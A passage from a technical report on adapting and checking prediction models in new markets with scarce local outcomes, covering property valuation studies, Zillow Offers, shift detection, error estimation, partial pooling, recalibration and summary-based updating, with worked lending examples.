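| Ridge regression | Combines separate regressions for each property type | 0.02 to 0.52 |
| Gradient boosting | Combines many decision trees | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours | Automates the search for comparables | Not given; errors often exceeded half the value |
| Depreciated replacement cost | Adds land value to the cost of rebuilding, less wear | −0.79 to −0.01 |
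| Language model | Adjusts the ridge estimate using comparables and context | −0.02 to 0.46 |

The Tesseract Academy judged gradient boosting the best method overall, but no method was accurate enough for taxation or formal valuation. Only 36% of the ridge regression estimates were within 20% of the sale price. The rebuilding formula did worse than predicting the average price for every home. Nearest neighbours did poorly, which is unsurprising because a method that relies on comparable sales loses the most accuracy when all the sales in the area are missing.

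The ridge model's average error was £69,646 when each of the nine areas counts equally. It rises to about £96,000 when each sale counts equally, because a third of the test sales were in one part of Cardiff where the average error was £174,127.

One part of Cardiff had 3,298 sales, the most of any test area, but the lowest R² for ridge regression. The highest R² was in a rural part of Powys with 867 sales. None of these sales were in the training data, so their number could not have helped the models in either place. Performance depended on how closely local homes followed patterns seen elsewhere. The Cardiff area contains several distinct submarkets, and the ridge model located homes only by postcode district, which was too coarse to separate them.

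The results also reflect missing information, because the data did not include the condition of any building. The Tesseract Academy gives the example of two terraced houses that look identical from outside but differ by £50,000 because one has been renovated. More local sales would help a model learn the average price of such houses, but not which ones had been renovated.

Valuations had much larger errors for types of property that are rarely sold. About a third of residential valuations were within 20% of the price, compared with 12.5% of non-residential ones. Shops, farms and factories make up a small share of the data, but they also vary more than houses, so the shortage of sales is probably only part of the reason.

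The test was in one respect easier than entering a new country, because the training data still included homes just outside each area, often in the same postcode district, with the same legal system and data fields.

### Moving a valuation model to another city

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Transfer Learning Powered Temporal Graph Networks for Cross-City Real Estate Appraisal*, counted the sales recorded on a large property website in 293 Chinese cities and found fewer than 1,000 in more than 60% of them. They used about 121,000 sales from Chengdu, Wuhan and Guangzhou to improve valuations in Mianyang, Shaoxing and Zhuhai, which had far fewer sales.

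The researchers trained models on the first 20, 100 or 500 sales in each smaller city and tested them on all later sales. Their method, MetaTransfer, gives less weight to large-city sales that make its local estimates worse. A simpler method trains an ordinary neural network on the large cities, then continues training it on the local sales. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors for the price per square metre.

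| City and number of local sales | Best model trained only on local sales | Simple transfer | MetaTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mianyang, 20 | 21.9% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Mianyang, 500 | 13.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Shaoxing, 20 | 22.4% | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| Shaoxing, 500 | 17.3% | 16.4% | 13.8% |
| Zhuhai, 20 | 45.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% |
| Zhuhai, 500 | 14.2% | 16.3% | 10.5% |

Data from other cities helped most when local sales were scarcest. With 20 local sales, MetaTransfer, which also uses data from other cities, did about as well in Mianyang as the best local model did with 500, and slightly better in Shaoxing. In Zhuhai, the best local model with 500 sales did better than MetaTransfer with 20.

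Transfer can also reduce accuracy. With 500 local sales in Zhuhai, simple transfer was less accurate than a model that used no data from other cities. MetaTransfer's advantage comes partly from its weighting and partly from a more elaborate model, which tracks how prices change in each residential community and its neighbours.

The choice of source city also affected accuracy. Removing Chengdu from the training data hurt accuracy most in nearby Mianyang. For Shaoxing, the most useful source was Guangzhou. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both cities being coastal, but with so few cities to compare, that explanation is only a guess.

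Every test in this study used at least 20 local sales. The French dataset used in *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling* (Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio, 2026) has no sales for three departments, Bas-Rhin, Haut-Rhin and Moselle. Homes do sell there, but the national sales data exclude these departments because they keep a separate land register.

The researchers first trained a model on satellite images and maps of 95,857 places across Europe. It turns any pair of coordinates into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes what the place is like. A valuation model can then learn from sales elsewhere how prices vary with these numbers, and use that to estimate prices in a department without sales. A town in Moselle that resembles towns in neighbouring departments will get an estimate similar to theirs.

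Holvoet and colleagues tested the embeddings on 200,000 French sales. Replacing coordinates with embeddings reduced the mean squared error of the log price by 21% for a simple regression and by 7% for boosted trees, which were already much more accurate. But the researchers split these sales at random, so most test homes probably had training sales nearby. The gains do not show how accurate the estimates are in the three departments for which the dataset has no prices. Towns that look alike from above can have different prices, for example because people in one can commute to better-paid jobs across the border.

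### Zillow Offers

Valuations can also be unreliable where many properties are sold. Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, repair them and resell them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In its third-quarter results, it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. The company said that house prices had been much harder to forecast than it had anticipated.

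A company that buys homes to resell has to predict what each one will sell for several months later, which is harder than estimating today's price. Suppose prices have been rising by 1.5% a month and the company expects this to continue for the four months it owns each home. If prices stop rising, every forecast will be about 6% too high. Owning thousands of homes does not reduce this risk, because the same mistake affects all of them.

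Sellers can also have information that the model lacks. Suppose a company values 100 similar-looking homes at $300,000 each. Half are worth $315,000 because they have new kitchens, and half are worth $285,000 because they have damp basements. The valuations are right on average. But if all the owners of damp homes accept an offer of $300,000, and only a third of the others do, three-quarters of the homes the company buys will be damp. It will overpay by an average of $7,500 per home. A company can therefore lose money on the homes it buys even if its AVM has no bias across all homes. A lender faces less of this risk when it values every home that borrowers offer as security, though borrowers may still choose the lender with the highest valuation.

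Zillow bought homes mainly in large metropolitan areas with many sales, so its losses are not evidence about markets with few sales. The losses also depended on how many homes it chose to buy and how much profit margin it allowed, so they do not measure the error of its models. In a market with few sales, a company would face the same two problems and take longer to notice them. If only three homes sell in a month, the company can hardly tell whether prices fell or cheaper homes happened to sell.

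## How can a model be checked when local outcomes are few or missing?

An organization that moves a model into a new market usually has the features of local cases long before it has their outcomes. A lender receives applications months before its first loan falls due, and a valuer can describe every house in a town where hardly any have sold. Comparing these features with the training data can show early on that local cases differ from those the model was trained on. The comparison cannot reveal concept shift, a change in how features relate to outcomes, so the user eventually also needs local outcomes.

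### Comparing the features of the two markets

The simplest comparison takes one column at a time. Lenders often use the population stability index, which divides a column into groups and adds up the differences in their shares:

index = Σ (target share − source share) × log(target share ÷ source share)

The index is 0 if the shares are the same, and by a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 indicates a large shift. In the earlier lending example, traders made up 10% of source borrowers and 80% of target borrowers, which gives an index of 2.5.

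Significance tests are of limited use for comparing borrowers in two markets. They measure whether a difference could be due to chance, and with enough records even a trivial difference is unlikely to be. With 10,000 borrowers in each market, a rise in the share of traders from 50% to 51.5% would be statistically significant at the 5% level but would hardly change a model's accuracy.

Single columns also hide unusual combinations of values, but a classifier can use all the columns at once. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, give the steps:

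1. Remove the outcome column from both datasets.
2. Add a new label, 0 for records from the first dataset and 1 for records from the second.
3. Train a classifier to predict the new label, and test it on records held back from training.
4. Read the AUC. Near 0.5, the classifier cannot tell the datasets apart. Near 1, it can do so easily.

In the lending example, a classifier that knows only each borrower's occupation would have an AUC of 0.85.

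A high AUC can also have a harmless cause. If one column holds the currency or the telephone prefix, the classifier will identify the country perfectly, even if the credit model ignores that column. The user should check which columns the classifier relies on and repeat the test without those that identify the country trivially.

Qian and colleagues compared 247,276 LendingClub loans from January 2018 to June 2019 with 29,409 loans from the following 15 months. The two periods looked very different, and a classifier could separate them with an AUC of 0.97. Yet in the run that used the classifier's output to weight the older loans, the credit model ranked borrowers about as well on newer loans (AUC 0.720) as in cross-validation on older ones (0.715).

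Part of the difference between the periods may come from how the researchers selected loans. They kept only loans that had ended. Every loan had a term of three or five years, so a loan from 2020 could be in the data only if the borrower had repaid or defaulted very early.

The classifier's output also shows which source records look most like the target, so a developer can test candidate models on those records. When Qian and colleagues did this while still training on all the older loans, the AUC on newer loans rose from 0.724 to 0.733. This was the best result from 20 settings, which they compared on the same newer loans, so the true gain is probably smaller.

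### Holding out whole regions

A developer with source data from several regions can simulate using the model in a new region by training it on all regions but one, testing it on the region left out, and repeating this for each region. The anaemia study did this with countries. A random split of the data is an easier test, as the poverty maps of Sri Lanka showed.

The spread of the results matters as much as their average. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten held-out regions, and it loses 9 points of accuracy in the worst one. If the new market were one more region of the same kind, the model would have a 1 in 11 chance of losing more than 9 points there. A new country is usually a bigger change than another region at home, so the real chance is probably higher.

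In *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on models that predict how many people commute between neighbourhoods. They trained one model on each of 48 American states and tested it on counties in all the others, 2,265 counties in total. Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of commuting that the predicted and actual flows have in common.

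The average score ranged from about 0.58 to 0.65, depending on which state supplied the training data. It varied much more with where the researchers used the model, from above 0.70 in parts of the Midwest to between 0.33 and 0.48 in some coastal areas. Swapping the state used for training with the state used for testing could change the score by up to 0.2. A developer who held out only one or two regions could easily have picked unusually easy or hard ones.

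Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each pair of places differed in 97 demographic features and 36 categories of local amenities. Larger differences went with lower accuracy for all four types of model tested. The association was far weaker for the most accurate type, a neural network, than for the two based on decision trees. Comparing features therefore gives some information about the likely loss of accuracy averaged over thousands of transfers, but a user with one target market needs to know how informative the comparison is about a single transfer or a single case.

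### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a check for individual cases. They had environmental maps in mind, where researchers take field samples in a few places and a model fills in the rest. The method marks the cases that are close enough to the training data for the model's tested accuracy to apply, which they call the area of applicability:

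1. Put all features on a common scale, then multiply each by its importance in the model, so that differences in features the model hardly uses count for little.
2. For each new case, find the distance to the nearest training record and divide it by the average distance between training records. The result is the case's dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for every training record, but measure its distance only to records outside its own cross-validation group.
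4. Set the threshold at the highest of these training values after removing outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile.
5. Count a new case as inside the area if its index is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a lender's training records are 2 apart on average and the threshold for the index is 0.4. An applicant who is 0.5 from the nearest record has an index of 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is inside the threshold. A trader who wants a $400 loan and is 3 from the nearest record has an index of 3/2 = 1.5, which is outside it.

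The choice of cross-validation groups affects both the distance threshold and the error reported with it. With random groups, most records have a close neighbour in another group, so the threshold is low and the error looks small. If each group is a whole region, the distances are longer, which raises the threshold. The area of applicability then covers more cases, but the developer has to report the higher error from the region test.

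The index also weights features by how much they matter in the source market. In the American model of science results described earlier, whether a student ate dinner would have had little weight, although it was a strong predictor in poorer countries. A student abroad who had not eaten dinner could therefore be well inside the area of applicability and still get a poor prediction.

### When a large shift does no harm

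In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested whether visible differences predict a loss of accuracy. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text descriptions, to decide whether images of tissue showed a tumour. They compared three reference hospitals, which used the same type of scanner, with two outside hospitals, which each used a different one.

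The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each outside hospital and measured each batch's distance from the reference images in four ways. They divided each distance by the distance that random batches from the reference hospitals would have.

| | First outside hospital | Second outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Two general distance measures | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
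| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlated features | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| AUC of a classifier telling the images apart | About twice normal | About twice normal |
| Change in the model's AUC for tumours | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by 0.03 to 0.05 |

All four measures flagged both hospitals, and the model did slightly better at the hospital that differed more on one of them. Distance measures add up all changes, whether or not they matter for the prediction. A new scanner, for example, can change the colours of an image without making tumours harder to recognize.

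The model's own output was more informative. Guan and Zhou measured how far its predicted probabilities were from 0.5 on average. This distance and the model's accuracy both fell at the first hospital and rose at the second. But the 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so they amount to two observations. The indicator would also miss concept shift, like any check that uses no local outcomes.

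A failed shift check is a reason to collect local outcomes sooner, but not enough by itself to justify abandoning the model. For a credit model, passing the check is only weak reassurance, because similar cases often have different outcomes.

### Estimating the target error from source records

One can estimate a finished model's error in the target market by averaging its errors on source records, using the importance weights described earlier. The estimate is a figure the user cares about, such as the share of wrong decisions, rather than an abstract distance.

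The source records may themselves be unrepresentative because of selective labels. Suppose a lender had 1,000 applicants in its source market, 600 of them salaried and 400 traders. It approved 540 of the salaried applicants and 100 of the traders. In the target market, 20% of applicants are salaried and 80% are traders. The rule "everyone repays" is wrong for 5% of salaried borrowers and 20% of traders, so its error in the target market will be 17% if like borrowers behave alike. The estimate depends on what the lender corrects for:

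| Correction | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| Past approvals only | 11.0% |
| Difference between markets only | 12.9% |
| Both | 17.0% |

To correct for both, the lender divides the importance weight by the chance that an applicant of that kind was approved. A trader gets a weight of 2 / 0.25 = 8, and a salaried borrower gets 0.33 / 0.9 = 0.37. A lender that kept no records of rejected applicants can get the same relative weights by comparing the target applicants directly with its approved borrowers.

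Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a more precise method for this combined problem. It relies on four assumptions:

- Among source cases with the same features, those with a recorded outcome are no more or less risky than the rest.
- Cases with the same features have the same outcomes in both markets.
- Every kind of source case has some chance of a recorded outcome.
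- No kind of case is vastly more common in the target market than in the source.

The data cannot confirm either of the first two. If they hold, the user proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the model's error on each source record with a known outcome.
2. Train a second model to predict this error from the features, and average its predictions over the target cases.
3. Find where the second model was wrong on the labelled source records, average those mistakes using the combined weights, and add the result to the estimate.
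4. Train the second model and the weights on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that they don't fit the quirks of the records they are correcting.

In the lending example, suppose the second model correctly predicts an error of 5% for salaried borrowers but predicts 15% for traders instead of the true 20%. Step 2 gives 13%. Step 3 corrects the prediction for traders, which is 5 points too low. Since traders make up 80% of the target, this adds 4 points, giving 17%.

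This correction makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes, because the remaining bias depends on the second model's error multiplied by the error in the weights. If the second model is off by 3 points and the weights are off by 10%, the final estimate is off by about 0.3 points.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. They made the outcome more common among older patients and hid it more often for them, leaving about 30% of patients at the first hospital with a recorded outcome.

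The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for the difference between hospitals overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as outcomes were hidden more selectively. When the researchers counted random error as well as bias, one of the simpler methods did about as well as the combined method at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

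They also applied the method to four real outcomes that doctors learn only by ordering a test, such as signs of damage to the heart muscle. For some hospitals and outcomes, the combined estimate of the error was well above the unadjusted one. Nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown, so these results show that the corrections can change the estimate substantially, but not that they were right.

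In further simulations, every method became more biased when the first or second assumption failed. If loan officers had approved traders after seeing their stalls, or if local traders defaulted at 30%, the estimate above would wrongly remain 17%.

### What a small number of local outcomes can rule out

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its target default rate is the 17% it would see if like borrowers behaved alike, or the 25% it would see if local traders are riskier. Of its first 50 loans to fall due, 9 default, or 18%. A suitable range for the true rate is the Wilson interval, which contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For an observed rate p among n loans, its 95% limits are

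[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 9 defaults in 50 loans, this gives about 10% to 31%, so the true rate could be 17% or 25%. For 68 defaults in 400 loans, it gives about 14% to 21%, which rules out 25%.

Fifty loans are still enough to detect a very high default rate. If 25 of them default, the confidence interval for the default rate runs from 37% to 63%, and the lender can stop lending at once.

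The number of outcomes needed to check a model depends on the question. The lender in the earlier example had a model that ranked borrowers well but predicted half the true risk for each one. Overall, 15% of borrowers defaulted, but the model predicted 7.5%. In the safest quarter of borrowers, 4% defaulted and the model predicted 2%. The table shows the approximate 95% ranges the lender would obtain if the default rates in its sample exactly matched the true rates.

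| Finished loans | Defaults | AUC | Overall default rate | Default rate in safest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 9% to 23% | 0.7% to 19.5% |
| 400 | 60 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 12% to 19% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 1,600 | 240 | 0.69 to 0.76 | 13% to 17% | 2.5% to 6.4% |

With 100 loans, the lender knows that the model ranks better than chance and that its average prediction is too low, but it needs far more loans to show that the 2% prediction for the safest quarter is wrong. Every loan contributes to the AUC, because each defaulter is compared with each borrower who repaid. Checking calibration means comparing predicted and actual default rates separately at each level of risk, and the safest quarter of the 100 loans includes only one default.

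The rule of thumb mentioned earlier asks for 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number for each model instead. The user decides how precisely to estimate several measures of performance, works out the sample each one requires, and takes the largest. For the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the formula is

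n = (1 − φ) ÷ (φ × SE²)

where φ is the frequency of the outcome and SE is the standard error the user will accept for the logarithm of the ratio. With a 15% default rate, estimating the ratio to within about 20% requires 655 loans.

Another measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 if predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 if high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For this lender, estimating the slope to within 0.2 takes about 1,560 loans, including 234 defaults. A rough estimate of the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, takes about 160 loans for a precision of 0.1. A small lender can therefore check the ranking and the average risk first, and wait for more loans before judging the probabilities for individual groups.

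### Testing the assumptions behind an estimate

A few local outcomes can also help test whether it is safe to rely on source data. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, study estimates of a model's error in the local market that combine labelled records from both markets. The average error on local records alone is an unbiased estimate under any shift, but it is noisy. Adding source records under an assumption such as covariate shift makes the estimate more precise, but wrong if the assumption is false. A large gap between the two kinds of estimate is evidence against the assumption.

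In the lending example, 1,000 reweighted source records gave a default rate of 17% with a standard error of 3 points. Suppose 100 of 400 local loans default (25%, with a standard error of 2.2 points). The gap of 8 points is just over twice its own standard error of 3.7 points, which is reasonable evidence that similar borrowers default at different rates in the two markets. With only 50 local loans, the gap's standard error would be nearly 7 points, and the test would probably not detect the difference.

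Finding no gap between the source and local markets in a small sample is therefore a poor reason to trust the source data. The risk is greatest when the two markets overlap only partly. Qiu and colleagues show that, in this case, a combined estimate can be arbitrarily far from the truth if its assumption fails, even as the sample grows.

### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

A lender with 400 finished loans may have 10,000 more that are not yet due. It has a prediction for every one of them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these predictions to make an estimate from the labelled cases more precise. For an average such as the default rate, it works like this:

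estimate = average outcome in the labelled sample + ω × (average prediction for all cases − average prediction for the labelled sample)

The second term corrects for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose 17% of the 400 finished loans defaulted, and the model that halves every risk predicts an average risk of 8% for those loans and 7.5% for all 10,400. The finished loans were slightly riskier than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 17%. With ω = 2, which makes up for the halved risks, it is 17% + 2 × (7.5% − 8%) = 16%.

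Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive the value of ω that gives the most precise estimate, and extend the method to other measures, including the AUC. For an average, the best achievable variance is

variance from labels alone × [1 − r² ÷ (1 + n/N)]

where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, n the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. The model's probabilities can be far too low without reducing the benefit, because only the correlation matters.

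The gain for credit is small. In the example, the correlation r is about 0.3, because even a good model cannot predict which individual borrower will default. The variance falls by 9%, which makes the 400 loans as informative as about 440. The gain for wealth maps is much larger. One satellite model reached a correlation of 0.83 in new countries. With that correlation and 10,000 places without a survey, 400 surveyed places would be as informative as nearly 1,200.

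When the model is poor, the method improves precision little or not at all, but it should not make the estimates worse. Zou and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 labelled records with predictions that were pure noise. The estimates of the average and the AUC were no more precise than those from the labels alone, and the confidence intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. This protection depends on choosing ω from the data, which gives a useless model a weight near zero. Some versions of the method fix ω at 1, and bad predictions can then make the estimates less precise than those from the labels alone. The guarantee also applies to large samples, so it may not hold for a lender with 50 loans.

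A user can get a more precise estimate of the model's AUC by using the model's own predictions this way. The method cannot improve the estimate of the model's mean squared error, because it would compare each prediction with itself and the correction would always be zero.

The basic form of the method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all local cases. Loans that have already fallen due are not a random sample if the lender's first customers differ from later ones. The user can weight the cases to correct for such differences, but only those that the features record.

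### Choosing which local cases to label

Sometimes the user can choose which cases to collect outcomes for. A health service can choose which children to test for anaemia, an aid agency which households to survey, and a lender which applicants to approve in a small trial. A random sample is safest because it needs no assumption about how cases with known outcomes differ from the rest. Outcomes are easier to get for homes that happened to sell or patients whose doctors ordered a test, but these cases may be unusual in ways the data don't show.

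A random sample can draw more heavily from some groups than others, as long as every case has a chance of selection above zero and the user records that chance. The user then weights each labelled case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. This helps most with small groups. If 2% of borrowers are farmers, a plain random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to learn much about the model's errors on farmers. The lender could instead label 100 farmers and 300 others, and weight the results.

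Uneven sampling makes the estimate of the overall default rate only slightly more precise. The estimate is most precise when the number of loans labeled in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For the lender with four equal risk bands, that means labeling about 60 loans from the safest band and 144 from the riskiest, which reduces the standard error from 1.8 percentage points to 1.6.

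The better reason to sample unevenly is that some errors matter more than others. If a lender approves everyone below a predicted risk of 10%, cases just under the cut-off are worth extra labels because an error there changes the decision. Cases outside the area of applicability and groups that are common locally but rare in the source data are also worth extra labels, because the source records contain the least information about them.

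Labels should also come from many places. Households in the same village tend to resemble one another, so each additional one adds less information. If a survey visits m households per village and the correlation between neighbours' outcomes is c, the variance of an estimate rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × c. With 20 households in each of 20 villages and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 400 households give about as much information as 138 chosen independently. Surveying four households in each of 100 villages would give as much as about 308, though the travel would cost more.

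The user should set some of the labelled cases aside before changing the model, and test the changed version only on those.

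## How can a model be adapted with only a little local data?

The more quantities a correction changes, the more local data a lender needs to estimate them. Methods that need little local data rely instead on the assumption that the two markets have something in common. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of how much local data they need, starting with the least.

| Method | Local data needed | Main assumption |
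|---|---|---|
| Correct the base rate | One overall outcome rate | Cases with the same outcome look alike in both markets |
| Reweight source records | Features of local cases, or public figures on them | Like cases have like outcomes |
| Pool local and outside rates | A few dozen outcomes | The target is a typical member of a group of markets |
| Adjust the model's intercept, then its slope | Dozens of outcomes, then over a thousand | The model ranks local cases well |
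| Update the model from summaries | Averages for local subgroups | The markets differ in many small, unrelated ways |
| Use a tabular foundation model | Dozens to hundreds of labelled records | Local patterns resemble those in its pretraining tables |
| Fine-tune a neural network | Hundreds of labelled records | Patterns from the source market are a useful starting point |

### Correcting the base rate

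The simplest correction adjusts only for how common the outcome is. It multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the outcome's odds in the target to its odds in the source, as in the earlier influenza example.

If 6.5% of loans default in the source market and 17% in the target market, the overall odds of default are 0.070 and 0.205, so the odds for every loan are multiplied by about 2.9. A predicted default probability of 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.327, a probability of about 25%. A lender can adjust its predictions this way before making any local loans if a regulator or another lender publishes a local default rate that uses the same definition of default as the lender.

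The correction is right under label shift, but under covariate shift it can make an accurate model inaccurate. In the earlier lending example, the model that includes occupation already predicts the correct rates of 5% for salaried borrowers and 20% for traders, and the overall rate is 17% only because the target has more traders. The correction would raise these predictions to about 13% and 42%, and the average prediction to 37%, more than twice the true rate.

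To avoid this, the lender should first average the model's predictions over its local applicants. If the average is already close to 17%, the base rate needs no correction.

### Reweighting: health insurance in California

Reweighting source records requires local features but no local outcomes. In an early test, *Distribution-Preserving k-Anonymity* (Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and Varshney, 2017) applied the method to American health insurers' decisions about whether to enter new areas after the Affordable Care Act. An insurer knew what its existing members cost, but for a new area it had only public figures on residents, such as their age and income.

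The researchers weighted existing members by the same ratio of population shares that Speakman's method uses for phone-based loans. This weighting assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to sign up in both places.

The researchers simulated the markets from a 2005 national survey of about 15,000 people. They used half of the records for training and weighted the other half to resemble 18 areas of California. The features were age, gender, education and income. The key measure was bias, the percentage by which the predicted average cost missed the true average, because an insurer mainly needs the average to be right. The table shows the average size of the bias across the 18 areas, ignoring its direction.

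| | Flexible model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Weights from a logistic regression | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Weights counted directly from population shares | 0.8% | 0.8% |

In the area with the largest error, direct weights cut the flexible model's bias from 6.0% to 0.3%. The bias grew slightly in two areas where it was already about 1% or less.

Direct counting worked because the four features form at most 480 combinations. It would fail in a credit table with 260 columns, where hardly any two people match on every column. Logistic regression can handle more features, but the weights it produced made the linear model worse on average.

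The method's main assumption is that similar people have similar costs in both markets. The test also guaranteed this, because both markets came from the same survey. Real areas can differ in medical prices, so Wei and colleagues suggest multiplying the predictions by a local cost-of-living factor. Even with the right weights, the features explained only about 3% of the variation in individual costs, so these models are useful for predicting average costs but not individual ones.

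### Partial pooling

Once a lender has a few local outcomes, it can combine its local default rate with the average rate in other markets:

estimate = w × local rate + (1 − w) × pooled rate

This is partial pooling, and the best weight w follows from the errors in the two rates. The local rate is wrong because of chance, with variance s²/n, where s² is the variance of outcomes within the market and n is the number of local loans. The pooled rate is wrong because the target differs from the average market, with variance t², the variance of true rates between markets. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of the estimate is

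w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means w × s²/n = (1 − w) × t². Solving for w gives

w = t² ÷ (t² + s²/n)

Suppose 18% of 50 local loans default, the pooled rate is 10%, and true rates vary between markets with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between markets, t², is then 0.0025, and the sampling variance of the local rate, s²/n, is 0.18 × 0.82/50, or about 0.00295. The weight on the local rate is t²/(t² + s²/n), or about 0.46, which gives a combined estimate of 13.7%. The typical error of this estimate is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the local rate alone and 5 for the pooled rate alone.

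The pooled rate carries as much weight as about 59 local loans (s²/t²). With 400 local loans at the same default rate, the local weight would be 0.87 and the estimate 17%.

The estimate can then serve as the target rate in a base-rate correction. With a source rate of 6.5%, a score of 10% would become 20%. Using the raw local rate of 18% instead would raise the same score to 26%.

The least certain input is usually t. If it were 1 point instead of 5, the estimate would be 10.3%, and if it were 10 points, 16.2%. A lender with data from only three other countries can hardly tell which of these values is right. Partial pooling also misleads when the target market is unlike the others. If the true local rate were 25%, the estimate from 50 loans would average only about 16%. The lender should therefore pool with markets it has reason to think are similar, rather than with every market it has data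 on.

Statisticians use the same formula for individual coefficients in a model. The less precise a coefficient's local estimate is, the further the formula moves it towards the average of the other markets.

### Adjusting the intercept and slope

A lender with local outcomes can also correct the imported model's scores directly. The usual method, called recalibration, fits a straight line to the log of the odds:

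new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept, a, raises or lowers all predictions, and the slope, b, spreads them out or draws them together. Neither changes the ranking of cases as long as b is positive, so recalibration cannot correct a model's poor ranking of local cases.

The earlier model predicted half of every borrower's true risk. With b fixed at 1, setting the intercept alone to about 0.82 raises the average prediction to match the 15% default rate.

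| Risk band | Original prediction | After changing the intercept | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4.4% | 4% |
| B | 4% | 8.7% | 8% |
| C | 8% | 16.6% | 16% |
| D | 16% | 30.3% | 32% |

This intercept multiplies all odds by about 2.3. With 50 loans, chance alone could easily make that factor 1.5 times too high or too low. With 400 loans, the typical error is about 16%.

Estimating the slope takes much more data. In the earlier calculation, it took about 1,560 loans to estimate it to within 0.2, so a lender with a few hundred should normally leave the slope at 1 or move it only part of the way towards the local estimate.

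Refitting every coefficient is even riskier. When a lender fits a linear model with p coefficients to n records, random error in the coefficients increases squared error by about p/n of what even a perfect model would have, provided n is much larger than p. With 10 coefficients, the increase is about 2.5% for 400 records and 20% for 50. With 260 columns and 50 loans, countless sets of coefficients can fit the loans perfectly, and most of them would predict new loans badly. Refitting improves predictions only if the source model's mistakes in the target market add more error than refitting does.

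### Updating a model from summary statistics

Local records sometimes exist but their owner will not share them. A credit bureau might publish only the number of loans, the average amount and the default rate for each occupation. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, developed a method called SAGE that updates a source model with such figures:

1. Train the model on source records.
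2. For each source record, calculate how the coefficients would have to move to fit that record better.
3. Use a regression to relate these movements to the record's subgroup, features and outcome.
4. Put the differences between target and source averages into that regression. The result estimates how the coefficients should move for the target market.
5. Move them only part of the way.

The fraction to move in the last step is

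(δ² + 1/n_source) ÷ (δ² + 1/n_source + 1/n_target)

where n_source is the number of source records, n_target is the number of local records behind the summaries, and δ² is the strength of the shift. SAGE estimates δ² by checking how far the gaps between the two markets' averages exceed what chance would produce. When the source sample is very large, the fraction is the partial pooling weight with δ² in place of t²/s².

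Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested SAGE on blood lead levels in an American health survey, moving models between survey years at least ten years apart. Each model had 1,000 source records. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over 15 pairs of years.

| Method | Summaries of 800 people | Summaries of 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
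| The same update, moved all the way | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Source records reweighted to match the summaries | 0.087 | 0.095 |

Correcting the model with averages from only 10 people reduced the error by about a fifth. But for some pairs of years, applying the full correction was worse than not correcting the model at all. This is direct evidence that a lender with very few local records should correct a model cautiously, even when it knows the right direction for the correction.

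In a second test, the researchers trained a neural network on 5,000 hospital payment records from California, then updated its last layer with summaries of 80 records from each of seven Midwestern states. The squared error fell by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. In Missouri and Indiana it hardly changed, and applying the full update made the predictions worse.

SAGE's step size is based on the assumption that the two markets differ in many small, unrelated ways. The lead data met this assumption only partly, but the method still helped. SAGE corrects the source model only once, so it is less accurate when that model is far from right. It also has no information about concept shift without a local average of the outcome.

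### Tabular foundation models

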